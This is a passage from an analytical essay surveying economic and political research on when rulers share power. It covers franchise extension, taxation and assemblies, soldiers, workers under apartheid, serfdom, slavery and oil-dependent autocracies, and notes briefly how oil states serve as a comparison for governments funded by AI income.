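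They also found that the effect was weaker in more unequal countries. In the example above, inequality makes a revolt more attractive, so it is harder for the elite to avoid granting the vote. But a very rich elite also has more to lose from democracy and may prefer to pay for repression, an option the original model leaves out.

The evidence from Britain is more mixed. Before the Reform Act of 1832, only 2 or 3 per cent of the English population could vote. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as support for their theory. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread Grey's statements.

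The reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members voted with events in their constituencies. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but rural riots had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings had more influence, and members were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats.

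The reformers won a large majority in the general election that followed. In the months before the vote, farm labourers had burned hayricks and broken threshing machines across southern England in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted how many of 2,818 such incidents took place within ten kilometres of each constituency, and found that places with more riots shifted further towards pro-reform candidates. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes this, tracing the largest estimates to a statistical method that ignores differences in how constituencies responded. He finds no good evidence that fear of revolution influenced voters.

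Even if the riots helped, the labourers who took part did not get the vote in 1832. It went mainly to middle-class householders and better-off tenant farmers. A frightened elite can make itself safer by admitting the group most able to lead a revolt and excluding everyone else.

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) looked beyond Europe at 270 moves towards democracy since 1800. Histories mention popular unrest before at least three-quarters of them. But only about 5 per cent fit the full theory, in which rulers knowingly give up power as a promise to redistribute income and the protesters then go home. In at least two-thirds of cases, rulers who meant to stay in power had made a serious mistake. For example, Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military dictator, held a referendum on his rule because he was certain he would win.

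Treisman had to judge from historical accounts whether a ruler could have done better, which is easier in hindsight. He also studied only cases where democracy followed, so his figures don't show how often similar mistakes did a ruler no harm. Still, his findings make it hard to believe that most rulers calculated like the elite in the model. The findings are less of a problem for the dependence argument as a whole, because misjudging the public is dangerous only if the ruler needs people's cooperation and can't force them to give it.

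### Taxes and information

Rulers need to know how big a harvest is before they can tax it. The political scientist David Stasavage argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that this problem helps explain why so many early societies governed through councils or assemblies. The Huron of the Great Lakes and the people of Tlaxcala in central Mexico did so before contact with Europeans. Their leaders had few officials who could measure land or collect dues, so they had to consult people who knew what could be collected. Dissatisfied people could also often move away, which gave leaders another reason to consult them.

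A ruler with a capable bureaucracy could rule without an assembly. By Stasavage's estimates, China's Song dynasty collected about a tenth of national output in the eleventh century, while the kings of England and France collected about a hundredth around 1300. The order in which officials and assemblies appeared also seems to have mattered. English kings had to ask parliaments for money long before they had many officials, and the larger state that came later had to answer to Parliament. In China the officials came first, and no comparable assembly developed.

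In *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), Ahmed and Stasavage tested the idea on a standard sample of 186 societies described by anthropologists and historians. Councils were more common where the quality of farmland varied a lot over short distances, which would have made it hard for outsiders to guess how much a particular field should yield. This is only a correlation, but it is informative because the way people governed themselves is unlikely to have determined the quality of their soil. Bureaucracies seem to have been an alternative to councils. Many councils included only nobles or heads of families, so even rulers who needed consent did not need it from everyone.

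In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied what taxpayers demand in return, using a tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where hardly anyone paid property tax. The provincial government sent collectors door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere.

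Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points, or almost a third, more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or hand in an evaluation of its work. Taking part cost people about a day's household income on average, so it required some commitment. The government chose the neighbourhoods at random, so the campaign itself must have caused the difference.

Weigel's experiment is strong evidence that people ask for more of a say when a state tries to tax them, even if most of them don't pay, but it doesn't show that the state then gives them more of a say. A government that raised much more of its money by taxing its people would have a stronger reason to listen to them, while one that relies on oil revenue can largely avoid bargaining with them.

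### Soldiers

Armies seem to be the clearest case of rulers needing many people. The sociologist Max Weber thought that democracy spread in Europe because the elite needed "the cooperation of the non-aristocratic masses" in war, and had to give them political power along with weapons. A promise of rewards after the war is hard to believe, because the ruler needs the soldiers much less once they have won. Giving them the vote makes such a promise credible, as in the franchise model.

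Britain's reform of 1918 fits this pattern well. It gave the vote to almost all men over 21, servicemen from the age of 19 and many women over 30. It also took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years, so Parliament evidently connected voting with military service. Italy's government widened the vote in 1912, while conscripts were fighting in Libya. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform in Europe.

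Military service affected taxes as well. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they mobilised mass armies. The spread of the vote by itself made much less difference. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the wartime increases to an argument people made at the time, that a state which conscripted the poor to fight should also tax the rich more heavily.

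This weakens some of the evidence for the franchise model. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent by 1927, as one would expect if new voters demanded redistribution. But those years include the First World War, which could account for much of the increase.

The wartime taxes also show why people might prefer votes to money. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918 but was down to 25 per cent by 1925, whereas British men who gained the vote in 1918 kept it.

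Many rulers have raised large armies without giving the soldiers any lasting rights. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, but until 1918 it weighted votes by how much tax people paid. The Soviet Union put more than thirty million people in uniform during the Second World War and remained a one-party state afterwards. More than a million black Americans served in that war, yet most of those from the South could not vote there for another twenty years. Soldiers who face execution for desertion can't easily refuse to fight, and soldiers from an excluded minority may get no support from the majority.

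Some countries that stayed out of the First World War also widened the vote. The Netherlands and Sweden introduced full male suffrage around the war's end. Sweden's conservatives gave way in November 1918, during revolution in Germany and protests at home, so the war may have mattered there mainly because it frightened them.

Treisman found that a wish to motivate soldiers explained at most 8 per cent of moves towards democracy. War more often promoted democracy by discrediting rulers who lost, or by bringing in foreign victors who imposed a new constitution, as the United States did in Japan. These routes have little to do with the ruler's need for willing soldiers.

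*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) gives more weight to rulers' need for armies than to their fear of revolt, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a weak test of whether fear of revolt matters, since workers can strike without guns and mutinous soldiers already have them.

### Workers and the end of apartheid

South Africa's mines and factories depended on black workers who could not vote. By the 1970s, employers needed more skilled and semi-skilled workers than the white population could supply. Elisabeth Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) describes how this dependence gave black workers the power to make apartheid expensive for the people who had profited from it.

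A wave of strikes began in Durban in 1973. The government legalised black trade unions in 1979, hoping to control them, but they grew quickly and joined the wider struggle against apartheid. The strikes and the mid-1980s uprising in the black townships made future profits much less certain, and companies invested less. In September 1985 a group of businessmen led by Gavin Relly, the chairman of the mining company Anglo American, flew to Zambia to meet the African National Congress (ANC), which was still banned in South Africa.

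Individual strikes could fail badly. In 1987 around 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks. The companies dismissed about 50,000 of them, and the union ended the strike without the pay rise it wanted. Wood argues that even when unions lost disputes, continued unrest reduced what businesses could expect to earn under apartheid, until many business leaders preferred a negotiated democracy.

The terms of the settlement made that choice easier. The ANC gave up its plans to nationalise the mines and banks, and the new constitution protected property. The white elite kept most of its wealth after Black South Africans gained the vote. Of the cases Treisman examined, this one fits the commitment theory most clearly, because the government may well have feared revolution and the agreement explicitly included redistribution.

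But labour was only one of the pressures on the government. Foreign banks and governments had imposed sanctions, the white share of the population was falling, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc made the ANC look less threatening. Wood's evidence shows how workers' pressure reached the government through business, but we can't tell from it how much longer apartheid would have lasted without that pressure.

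Wood's other case, El Salvador, complicates the dependence argument. Before the civil war of the 1980s, its elite lived largely from coffee estates and relied on the army to keep farm workers obedient and their wages low. The rebels' long war put pressure on the elite to give way, but it also damaged the estates, and much of the elite's money moved into trade and services. By the peace agreement of 1992, many wealthy families could accept democracy because they depended less on farm workers and on controlling them.

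Industrial workers seem to have been unusually effective opponents of autocracy. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig collected data for *Who Revolts?* (2019) on who took part in mass movements against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers or the urban middle classes dominated a movement than when other groups, such as peasants or soldiers, did. The result was more robust for industrial workers than for the middle classes.

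This fits the idea that bargaining power comes from being hard to replace. Factory workers work in one place, often belong to unions and can stop production by staying home. But they also live in more industrial countries, where democracy may be more likely for other reasons, and people may join a movement because the regime already looks weak. Dahlum and her colleagues controlled for some of these differences, but they couldn't rule out the rest because workers can't be randomly assigned to protest movements.

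A government may also need workers to accept hardship. In 1989 Poland's Communist leaders faced an economic crisis and hoped that including the trade union Solidarity would win its support for painful measures such as price rises. They agreed to partly free elections, expected to do well, and lost almost every seat open to competition. The rulers gave workers political power because they could not offer them more money, which is almost the reverse of the franchise model.

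### Elites who wanted more voters

Some historians and economists think that elites widened the vote for reasons of their own. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the British elite wanted to stop politicians from buying support with favours.

Suppose a politician has 100,000 to spend and there are 1,000 voters. He can win a bare majority by giving 501 of them favours worth about 200 each. This is a better way to win than spending the same money on a clean water supply worth 50 to everyone. With 10,000 voters, the favours would be worth only about 20 each, so the water supply would win more votes. Members of the elite who were not receiving favours, or who feared cholera, could therefore gain from a larger electorate even if nobody was threatening them.

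Britain's growing industrial towns did need drains and clean water, and their councils spent more on such services over the nineteenth century. But the theory seems to explain few cases elsewhere. Treisman found evidence of this motive in only 1 or 2 per cent of moves towards democracy, although he agrees that early nineteenth-century Britain may be one such case.

Competition between parties is another possible motive for extending the vote. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the House of Commons, helped defeat a Liberal reform bill, and in 1867 he passed a more generous one. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he did this to win votes. His reform increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where it was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties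 saw reform as inevitable after riots and mass meetings, and each wanted to control the details.

The election result alone doesn't settle the matter, because a party can miscalculate, and Disraeli may have cared more about staying in office in 1867 than about the next election. The motives also overlapped. Treisman classes Britain's 1884 reform as a probable case of both party competition and concessions to prevent revolt. William Gladstone's Liberals expected the new rural voters to support them, and demonstrations in the countryside had alarmed some members of Parliament.

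This objection weakens the claim that only pressure from below produces broader rule. But the elite groups in these explanations could gain from new voters because they already competed in elections that could remove a government. A ruler who faces no such elections has no rival party competing with him for new voters.

### Schools that taught obedience

Mass schooling looks like one of the clearest benefits people gained from being needed, because employers wanted literate workers and governments wanted capable soldiers. Acemoglu and Robinson instead present schooling as a result of democracy. In England, the share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900, after many working men had gained the vote.

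In France, however, their figures show primary enrolment rising from 51 to 68 per cent under the Second Empire, when Louis Napoleon ruled as an autocrat for much of the time. Agustina Paglayan studied 109 countries over 200 years in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) and found that state primary schooling typically began almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of countries, most children already had access to a primary school by the time democracy arrived. Democracy therefore made little difference to enrolment on average, though it did raise it in the minority of countries where most children had lacked access.

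Paglayan argues that many rulers built schools to make people easier to govern. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling in the rebel provinces, and officials wanted the schools to teach respect for authority. Similarly, according to Aidt and Franck, the British Whigs who passed the 1832 Act promoted mass literacy because they thought it necessary for a stable society that people like themselves would naturally govern.

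Economic need may still have played a part, but a weaker one than the benefits of schooling suggest. Von Knebel notes that educating a workforce takes decades to yield returns, which are spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to pay for it. A government worried about the next rebellion had a more urgent motive to provide schooling.

Paglayan's findings show that a ruler can need people to be capable and loyal, spend heavily on them, and give them no political power in return. Schooling did not always keep people obedient, as South Korea's generals discovered in 1987. But the state controlled what these schools taught, and many people who learned to read in them still could not vote.

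## When needing people leads rulers to coerce them

Rulers who needed people's labour have often enslaved them or tied them to the land. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) that forced labour was the most common kind of labour in most ancient civilisations. Landowners have sometimes imposed it even where workers were scarce and should have had the most bargaining power, which is a serious problem for the dependence argument.

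### Free land and unfree peasants

Russian peasants were free to leave their landlords in 1550, but a century later they were serfs. Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) attributes the change to a shortage of labour. Where good land is free, hired workers will expect to earn as much as they could on their own farms, which leaves nothing for an employer. Even if a government gives all the land to landlords, they will compete for workers as long as peasants can move, and wages will stay high. Landlords can live off other people's work only if the peasants cannot leave. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all coexist, although any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, so it had no large landlord class.

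Moscow's rulers wanted such a class because they needed soldiers. They were at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for 50 of the 103 years after 1492, and they couldn't pay a large army out of taxes, so they gave their soldiers estates to live on. But an estate was worth little without peasants, and after 1552 many peasants fled to better land that Russia had conquered along the Volga. The greatest nobles could attract workers by offering them protection. Ordinary landholders could not, so they pressed the state to stop peasants from moving. The law code of 1649 made it a crime for peasants to leave. Weber had expected a need for soldiers to bring political rights, but in Russia it led the state to take away peasants' freedom.

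Domar admitted that his theory leaves out politics. Scarce labour gives landowners a reason to want serfdom but doesn't guarantee that the government will impose it. He could not explain why serfdom failed to return in England after the Black Death.

### After the Black Death

The plague killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. By about 1500, almost all peasants in western Europe were free, while lords east of the river Elbe were turning some of Europe's freest peasants into serfs. Robert Brenner's *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976) uses this contrast to argue that population alone cannot explain serfdom. Historians had said that western lords had to offer better terms to keep their tenants, while eastern lords who had lost tenants had to tie down the rest. Each explanation makes sense from one side's point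 of view, so we cannot tell from the shortage of people alone which side would win.

English lords tried to coerce peasants by charging them impossible fees for permission to leave, and new laws held down wages. By 1400, peasants had defeated the attempt by revolting and fleeing. Lords in Catalonia came closer to success, but peasants raised armies, and the fighting ended only in 1486, with a settlement that gave the peasants personal freedom and secure rights to their land.

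Brenner thinks western peasants won because they were better organised. Villages in western Germany had struggled with their lords for generations over common land and rents, and many had won written charters and the right to elect their own magistrates. Colonists had settled much of the east under the lords' direction. Their villages were smaller, usually had a single lord, and rarely obtained such charters. The historian Heide Wunder replied in 1978 that eastern villages had governed themselves more than Brenner thought, so this part of his explanation remains disputed.

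Other historians stress that western peasants had more towns to flee to. Brenner points out that towns held more than a tenth of the population in only a few regions, that their guilds often kept newcomers out, and that the Catalan peasants won without much help from townspeople. But peasants could also escape to another lord who had empty farms, so they may have had alternatives even where towns were small.

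### How scarcity can increase or reduce coercion

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the same shortage of workers could either increase or reduce coercion. An employer decides how much to spend on force, which can mean guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. A worker who refuses his terms gets what she could earn elsewhere, *u*, minus the harm he can do to her before she escapes, *g*, so he has to offer her only *u* − *g*.

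If she accepts, her effort determines the chance *a* that the work succeeds and produces something worth *V*. The employer can't observe her effort directly, so he pays her if the work succeeds and may punish her if it fails. One more unit of force lets him cut the payment for success by one unit, which saves him *a* on average. Force is therefore most valuable to an employer who wants people to work hard.

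When workers become scarce, less is produced and prices rise, so *V* goes up. The employer then wants more effort and uses more force to get it. But scarcity also raises *u*, because other employers pay more. In the model, a higher *u* leads him to use less force, even though the worker has more reason to leave. Her effort has become more expensive, so he settles for less of it. He then pays for success less often, so force saves him less. Scarcity increases coercion only if it raises *V* by more than it raises *u*.

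Suppose that, given the costs of effort and force, the employer does best to use force equal to half the gap between *V* and *u*.

| | Value of output (*V*) | Earnings elsewhere (*u*) | Force (*g*) | What the worker gets (*u* − *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Shortage mainly raises prices | 112 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| Shortage mainly raises earnings elsewhere | 104 | 50 | 27 | 23 |

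If prices rise more than workers' options elsewhere improve, workers are worse off even though their labour is scarcer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this happened in eastern Europe, where western buyers kept grain prices high and towns were few and weak. They think the plague did more in the west to improve what peasants could get elsewhere.

Each employer's use of force also makes coercion easier for the others. If half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, each one-unit rise in the average force employers use lowers *u* by one unit. Landlords who agree to return one another's runaways therefore all gain, which helps explain why they cared so much about laws against workers moving.

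Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tested the theory on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, lords coerced peasants more where land was plentiful relative to labour, though the effect weakened as land became more abundant. This is good evidence that scarce labour encourages coercion where lords have the power to coerce. But because all of these villages were already under serfdom, it doesn't explain how lords got that power, which was Brenner's question.

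### Was American slavery decaying?

The American South largely fit Domar's theory, with abundant fertile land, a valuable crop and courts that enforced slavery. But people have often assumed that slavery was bound to disappear because free workers have more reason to work well. If so, the Civil War may only have ended a system that was already failing.

Slave prices in the 1850s suggest that buyers did not expect slavery to end soon. The average price roughly doubled during the decade, according to estimates by the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch. If buyers had expected slavery to end within ten years, prices should have been much lower. For example, a buyer who expected to earn 80 a year from a person's labour after upkeep, and could earn 8 per cent interest elsewhere, would pay about 900 for thirty years of that income but only about 540 for ten. By 1860 the four million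 enslaved people were worth about $3 billion to their owners, more than all the country's railways and factories.

Planters complained that slaves were too expensive to be profitable. Domar explains why they would have said this even if slavery was very profitable. Buyers bid up the price of a slave until they could expect to earn little more than the ordinary rate of interest on the purchase. The large gains went to people who already owned slaves as prices rose, and who also owned any children those slaves had.

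Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman went further in *Time on the Cross* (1974), calculating that Southern slave farms produced about 35 per cent more than free Northern farms did from the same amount of land, labour and capital. Gavin Wright objected that their figures came from 1860, when cotton harvests were exceptional and British demand was strong, so the figures partly measured how valuable cotton was that year. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode later found that the amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day had risen about fourfold since 1801, largely because planters had adopted better varieties of cotton.

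Enslaved people also worked longer than they would have chosen to. Ransom and Sutch estimate that freed people and their families worked about a third fewer hours after emancipation. Output per person fell, but the lost output had come from work that people stopped doing once they had a choice. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion always makes people work harder and always harms workers more than it helps employers.

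These criticisms weaken the claim that slavery was efficient, but they don't show that it was about to collapse. Wright argued that the cotton boom was nearing its end and that British demand would have grown much more slowly after 1860 even without a war. Slave prices would then probably have fallen. But an owner would have kept profiting from the people he already held as long as their work was worth more than their upkeep. Domar found no good evidence that slavery was dying out.

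Slavery may have been more vulnerable politically. As the price of slaves rose, the share of Southern white families who owned them fell from about 36 per cent in 1830 to about 25 per cent in 1860, and poorer white people might in time have turned against the system. But slaveholders brought on the crisis while slavery was still flourishing. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of new territories, and seven states left the Union before he took office. Slaveholders had great wealth to protect, and the war that followed destroyed it. So slavery may have helped to bring about its own end because slaveholders feared losing it, even though it was still profitable.

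### Why Russia kept a system that made it poorer

Russia's abolition of serfdom in 1861 gives a clearer measure of how much forced labour harms a country. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, studied 46 provinces of European Russia. Serfs made up almost none of the rural population in Arkhangelsk but 83 per cent in Mogilev, so emancipation should have changed Mogilev much more. They compared changes in harvests, industry and people's height in provinces with many serfs and with few, after allowing for each province's earlier trend. They also used Catherine the Great's confiscation of the Church's serfs a century earlier, which gave some provinces fewer private serfs for reasons that had little to do with their later growth.

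Abolishing serfdom raised Russia's national output by 17.7 per cent and its industrial output by 37 per cent, according to *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the published results. People born to former serf families after emancipation were 0.78 centimetres taller than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that they ate better as children.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from a change in incentives. A serf who produced more showed his landlord that he could pay more, so he could expect higher demands the next year. The law of 1861 fixed what former serfs owed, so they could keep anything extra. Three-quarters of emancipation's effect on harvests appeared within ten years. Markevich and Zhuravskaya also found that harvests improved only in provinces where landlords had not kept their demands fixed before emancipation. The land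 reform that followed cancelled almost half the gain, mainly because many village communes periodically redistributed their members' plots, which gave families less reason to improve their land.

Landlords could do better with serfs than with free workers, even if serfdom made the country poorer. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and costs 70 in wages, while a serf produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. The landlord makes 30 from the free worker and 50 from the serf. In Domar's account, an owner will free his workers only if their extra output exceeds the extra cost of paying them. In this example, freeing the serf would add 20 in output but 40 in costs.

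Both sides could have gained from a deal. If the serf became free, produced 100 and paid the landlord 55 a year, the serf would keep 45 instead of 30 and the landlord would get 55 instead of 50. But the landlord would have to trust the serf not to leave, and the serf would have to trust the landlord not to raise the payment. The government could have enforced such deals, but it depended on the nobles to staff its army and offices and was slow to interfere with their property.

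Serfdom also served the elite very well. *How Extractive Was Russian Serfdom?* (Korchmina and Malinowski, 2026) estimates that inequality in Moscow Province in 1811 was about 95 per cent of the highest level possible without pushing people below subsistence. Serf prices from the decades before 1861 give little sign that owners had stopped profiting, except in Lithuania.

Only defeat in the Crimean War persuaded the Russian government that it could not put off reform. It freed the serfs but protected the landlords' interests by paying them most of the price of the land they gave up. The former serfs then had to repay the state over 49 years. Serfdom had lasted more than two centuries after the law code of 1649, and the monarchy lasted another 56 years after abolition.

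### When force stops paying

Rulers who need workers are more likely to include them when the workers can leave or act together. The labour shortage after the plague helped English peasants because they could find another lord. American slaveholders used the law to deny enslaved people such alternatives. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped, so reaching a free state offered less protection.

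Coercion also depends on how easily an employer can supervise the work. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that forced labour suits heavy, repetitive tasks better than work that needs care. An overseer can weigh the cotton a person has picked, but he can't easily tell whether a craftsman is doing his best. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that coerced workers have reason to avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their employer, since he would then coerce them harder.

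Many Russian landlords therefore let serfs run their own trades in return for a money payment. Korchmina and Malinowski found 36 former serfs among the richest 1 per cent of households in Moscow Province, but their success did nothing for the legal rights of those who were still serfs. Under apartheid, by contrast, black workers whose skills employers needed also had unions, which could demand rights for everyone.

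Force must also be expensive or unreliable. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where almost nine in ten people were enslaved, a revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery and led to Haiti's independence. In British Jamaica, enslaved people made up a similar share of the population, but slavery survived several revolts until Parliament abolished it in the 1830s. One important difference was that the French Revolution had divided Saint-Domingue's white population and the soldiers who were supposed to protect it.

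A ruler or landowner who doesn't need people's labour has no reason to force them to work. Domar thought population growth could eventually end serfdom this way, leaving the serfs "free provided they stay poor". As the population grew, a free worker's wage would fall until it was no higher than the cost of keeping a serf.

But people whose labour nobody needs can still be in danger. In the sixteenth century many English landlords turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer workers, and evicted villagers who were by then legally free. In the 1830s white settlers in Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land and had little use for their labour. The US government forced about 16,000 Cherokees to move west, and as many as 4,000 may have died. Planters then used slaves to grow cotton on some of the land.

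## Oil states and rulers who do not need their people's taxes

Rulers who export oil can pay for a government without taking much money or work from most of their people. An oil industry needs few workers, and most of its customers are abroad. If bargaining with taxpayers leads rulers to share power, rulers with oil should share less power and keep it longer. Oil states are the closest historical case to government that doesn't depend on its people's taxes, so people who expect income from AI to fund governments often compare it with oil income.

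### The rentier state

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used Iran to describe what he called a rentier state, one that receives large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where the government receives the rents directly and only a few people help produce them, while the majority share or spend them. Giacomo Luciani contrasted states that have to tax a domestic economy with states that mainly distribute money from outside. He thought people who paid little or no tax would be less likely to demand a say in government.

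*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) draws on studies of individual countries to explain how oil money might keep an autocrat in power, for example by allowing low taxes. Before Kuwait exported oil, its ruling family relied on money from merchants in the pearl trade, and in 1938 the merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected assembly. He dissolved it within months. Jill Crystal found that oil revenue later made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

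A ruler can also spend oil money on jobs, subsidies and favours, as Mexico's ruling party did during the oil boom of the 1970s. Or he can spend it on soldiers and police. In the 1990s, the Republic of Congo used its oil revenue to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

Some Middle East specialists doubt the argument about taxes. John Waterbury found that heavy taxation in the region had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but hardly ever demands for democracy. Iran, the case the theory began with, is also hard to reconcile with it. The Shah had very large oil revenues and spent much of them on his army, yet a mass uprising overthrew him in 1979.

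### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's score on a ten-point scale of democracy with its oil exports five years earlier, measured as a share of its economy. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's own earlier score. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points.

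Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and its income seldom goes straight to the state. Oil's effect was also much larger in poor countries. Suppose a country of twenty million people discovers oil and starts exporting $10 billion of it a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points if its income per head was $800 before the discovery, but by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

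Ross then added measures of taxes, government spending and military spending to see how much of oil's effect they could explain. The estimated effect shrank by 17 per cent when he included taxes, 7 per cent with government spending and 6 per cent with military spending. The measures were crude, and most of the link between oil and autocracy remained unexplained.

He reports a more serious problem in a footnote. When he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a significant effect. Oil exporters differ from other countries in lasting ways, and several of them were small monarchies under British protection before anyone found oil there. Such differences might explain why they are autocracies today.

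In their 2011 article, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo mainly compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found signs of a resource curse in only eight of the 53 oil- or mineral-reliant countries they examined. In their main regression, which covered 163 countries, higher oil income was followed by slightly more democracy.

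Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that the effect of oil had changed. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. A study that combines the years before and after this shift could easily miss an effect that began only when rulers got the money.

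The change is clear in their data on the yearly chance of a move to democracy. A major producer here means a country with oil income of more than $500 per head, in 2007 prices.

| Period | Other countries | Major oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, an autocracy without much oil would have about a 54 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, compared with about 15 per cent for a major oil producer. Oil states became a little more democratic on average after the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo saw this as evidence against the resource curse, but Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil democratized much more.

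Oil states clearly fell behind on democracy after about 1980, even when Andersen and Ross controlled for lasting differences between countries and for the spread of democracy in each region. The size of the effect is much less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They roughly calculate that oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within the oil-rich autocracies. They also acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change.

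Oil seems to have had the opposite effect in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that this is because a rich elite in an unequal country fears democracy less when oil revenue can pay for what poor voters want. In the franchise model, oil can therefore both weaken people's demand for the vote and reduce what the rich lose by granting it.

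### Protection from rival autocrats

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) separated moves to democracy from takeovers by other autocrats in data on 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. In a typical year, an autocracy had a 2.4 per cent chance of giving way to another autocracy and a 2.2 per cent chance of giving way to democracy.

Countries with more oil on average were less likely to become democracies. But when a country's oil income rose above its own average, its chance of becoming a democracy hardly changed, while the risk of another autocratic group taking over fell. The coefficient on the logarithm of oil income per head was −0.347, so doubling that income multiplies the odds of such a takeover by

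e^(−0.347 × 0.693) ≈ 0.79.

This would cut the yearly risk of a takeover from 2.4 to about 1.9 per cent. If the chance of democracy stayed the same, the regime's expected lifetime would rise from about 22 years to 24. A tenfold increase, which a poor country might see when it starts exporting oil, would raise it to about 30 years.

Wright and colleagues also found that autocracies spend more on their armed forces as oil income rises, and suggest that this deters coups. Since insiders remove most dictators who lose power by force, a ruler may gain more from spending money to keep officers loyal than from spending it to keep the public quiet. It is hard to tell whether officers stay loyal because of higher pay or because the ruler can afford a second force to watch them.

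These results partly conflict with those of Andersen and Ross. Wright and colleagues found no clear effect on moves to democracy even after 1980. But they counted only complete changes of regime, which are rare, whereas Andersen and Ross also measured small changes in a democracy score. The margin of error in the later period is also wide enough to hide a real effect. Ross (2013) reviewed the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. The evidence that it does so by removing the need for taxes is weaker.

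### Who benefits from the oil

A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still treat them well. Kuwait and Qatar provide their citizens with free schooling and health care, subsidised housing and power, and no personal income tax. Most Kuwaitis with a job work for the state. Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the west coast of Africa, began exporting large amounts of oil in the 1990s, and by about 2010 its output per head was close to Portugal's. Yet a child born there is still more than ten times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in Qatar. Life expectancy is in the low sixties, compared with about eighty in the two Gulf states. (The Gulf figure is somewhat flattering, because many foreign workers arrive young and healthy and leave before they grow old.)

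Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since he overthrew his uncle in 1979, and his son is vice-president. A French court convicted the son of embezzling public money, some of which he had spent on a mansion in Paris. Officials credited Obiang with about 95 per cent of the vote in the 2022 election.

The Gulf monarchies are much more generous to their citizens, but they don't give them control of the government either. Kuwait's elected parliament was unusually powerful for the region because it could question and remove ministers, but the emir suspended it in 2024. Qatar held its first election for part of its legislative council in 2021 and abolished such elections in 2024. Citizens of these countries are far healthier and richer than most people in Equatorial Guinea, but they have little more power to remove their ruler.

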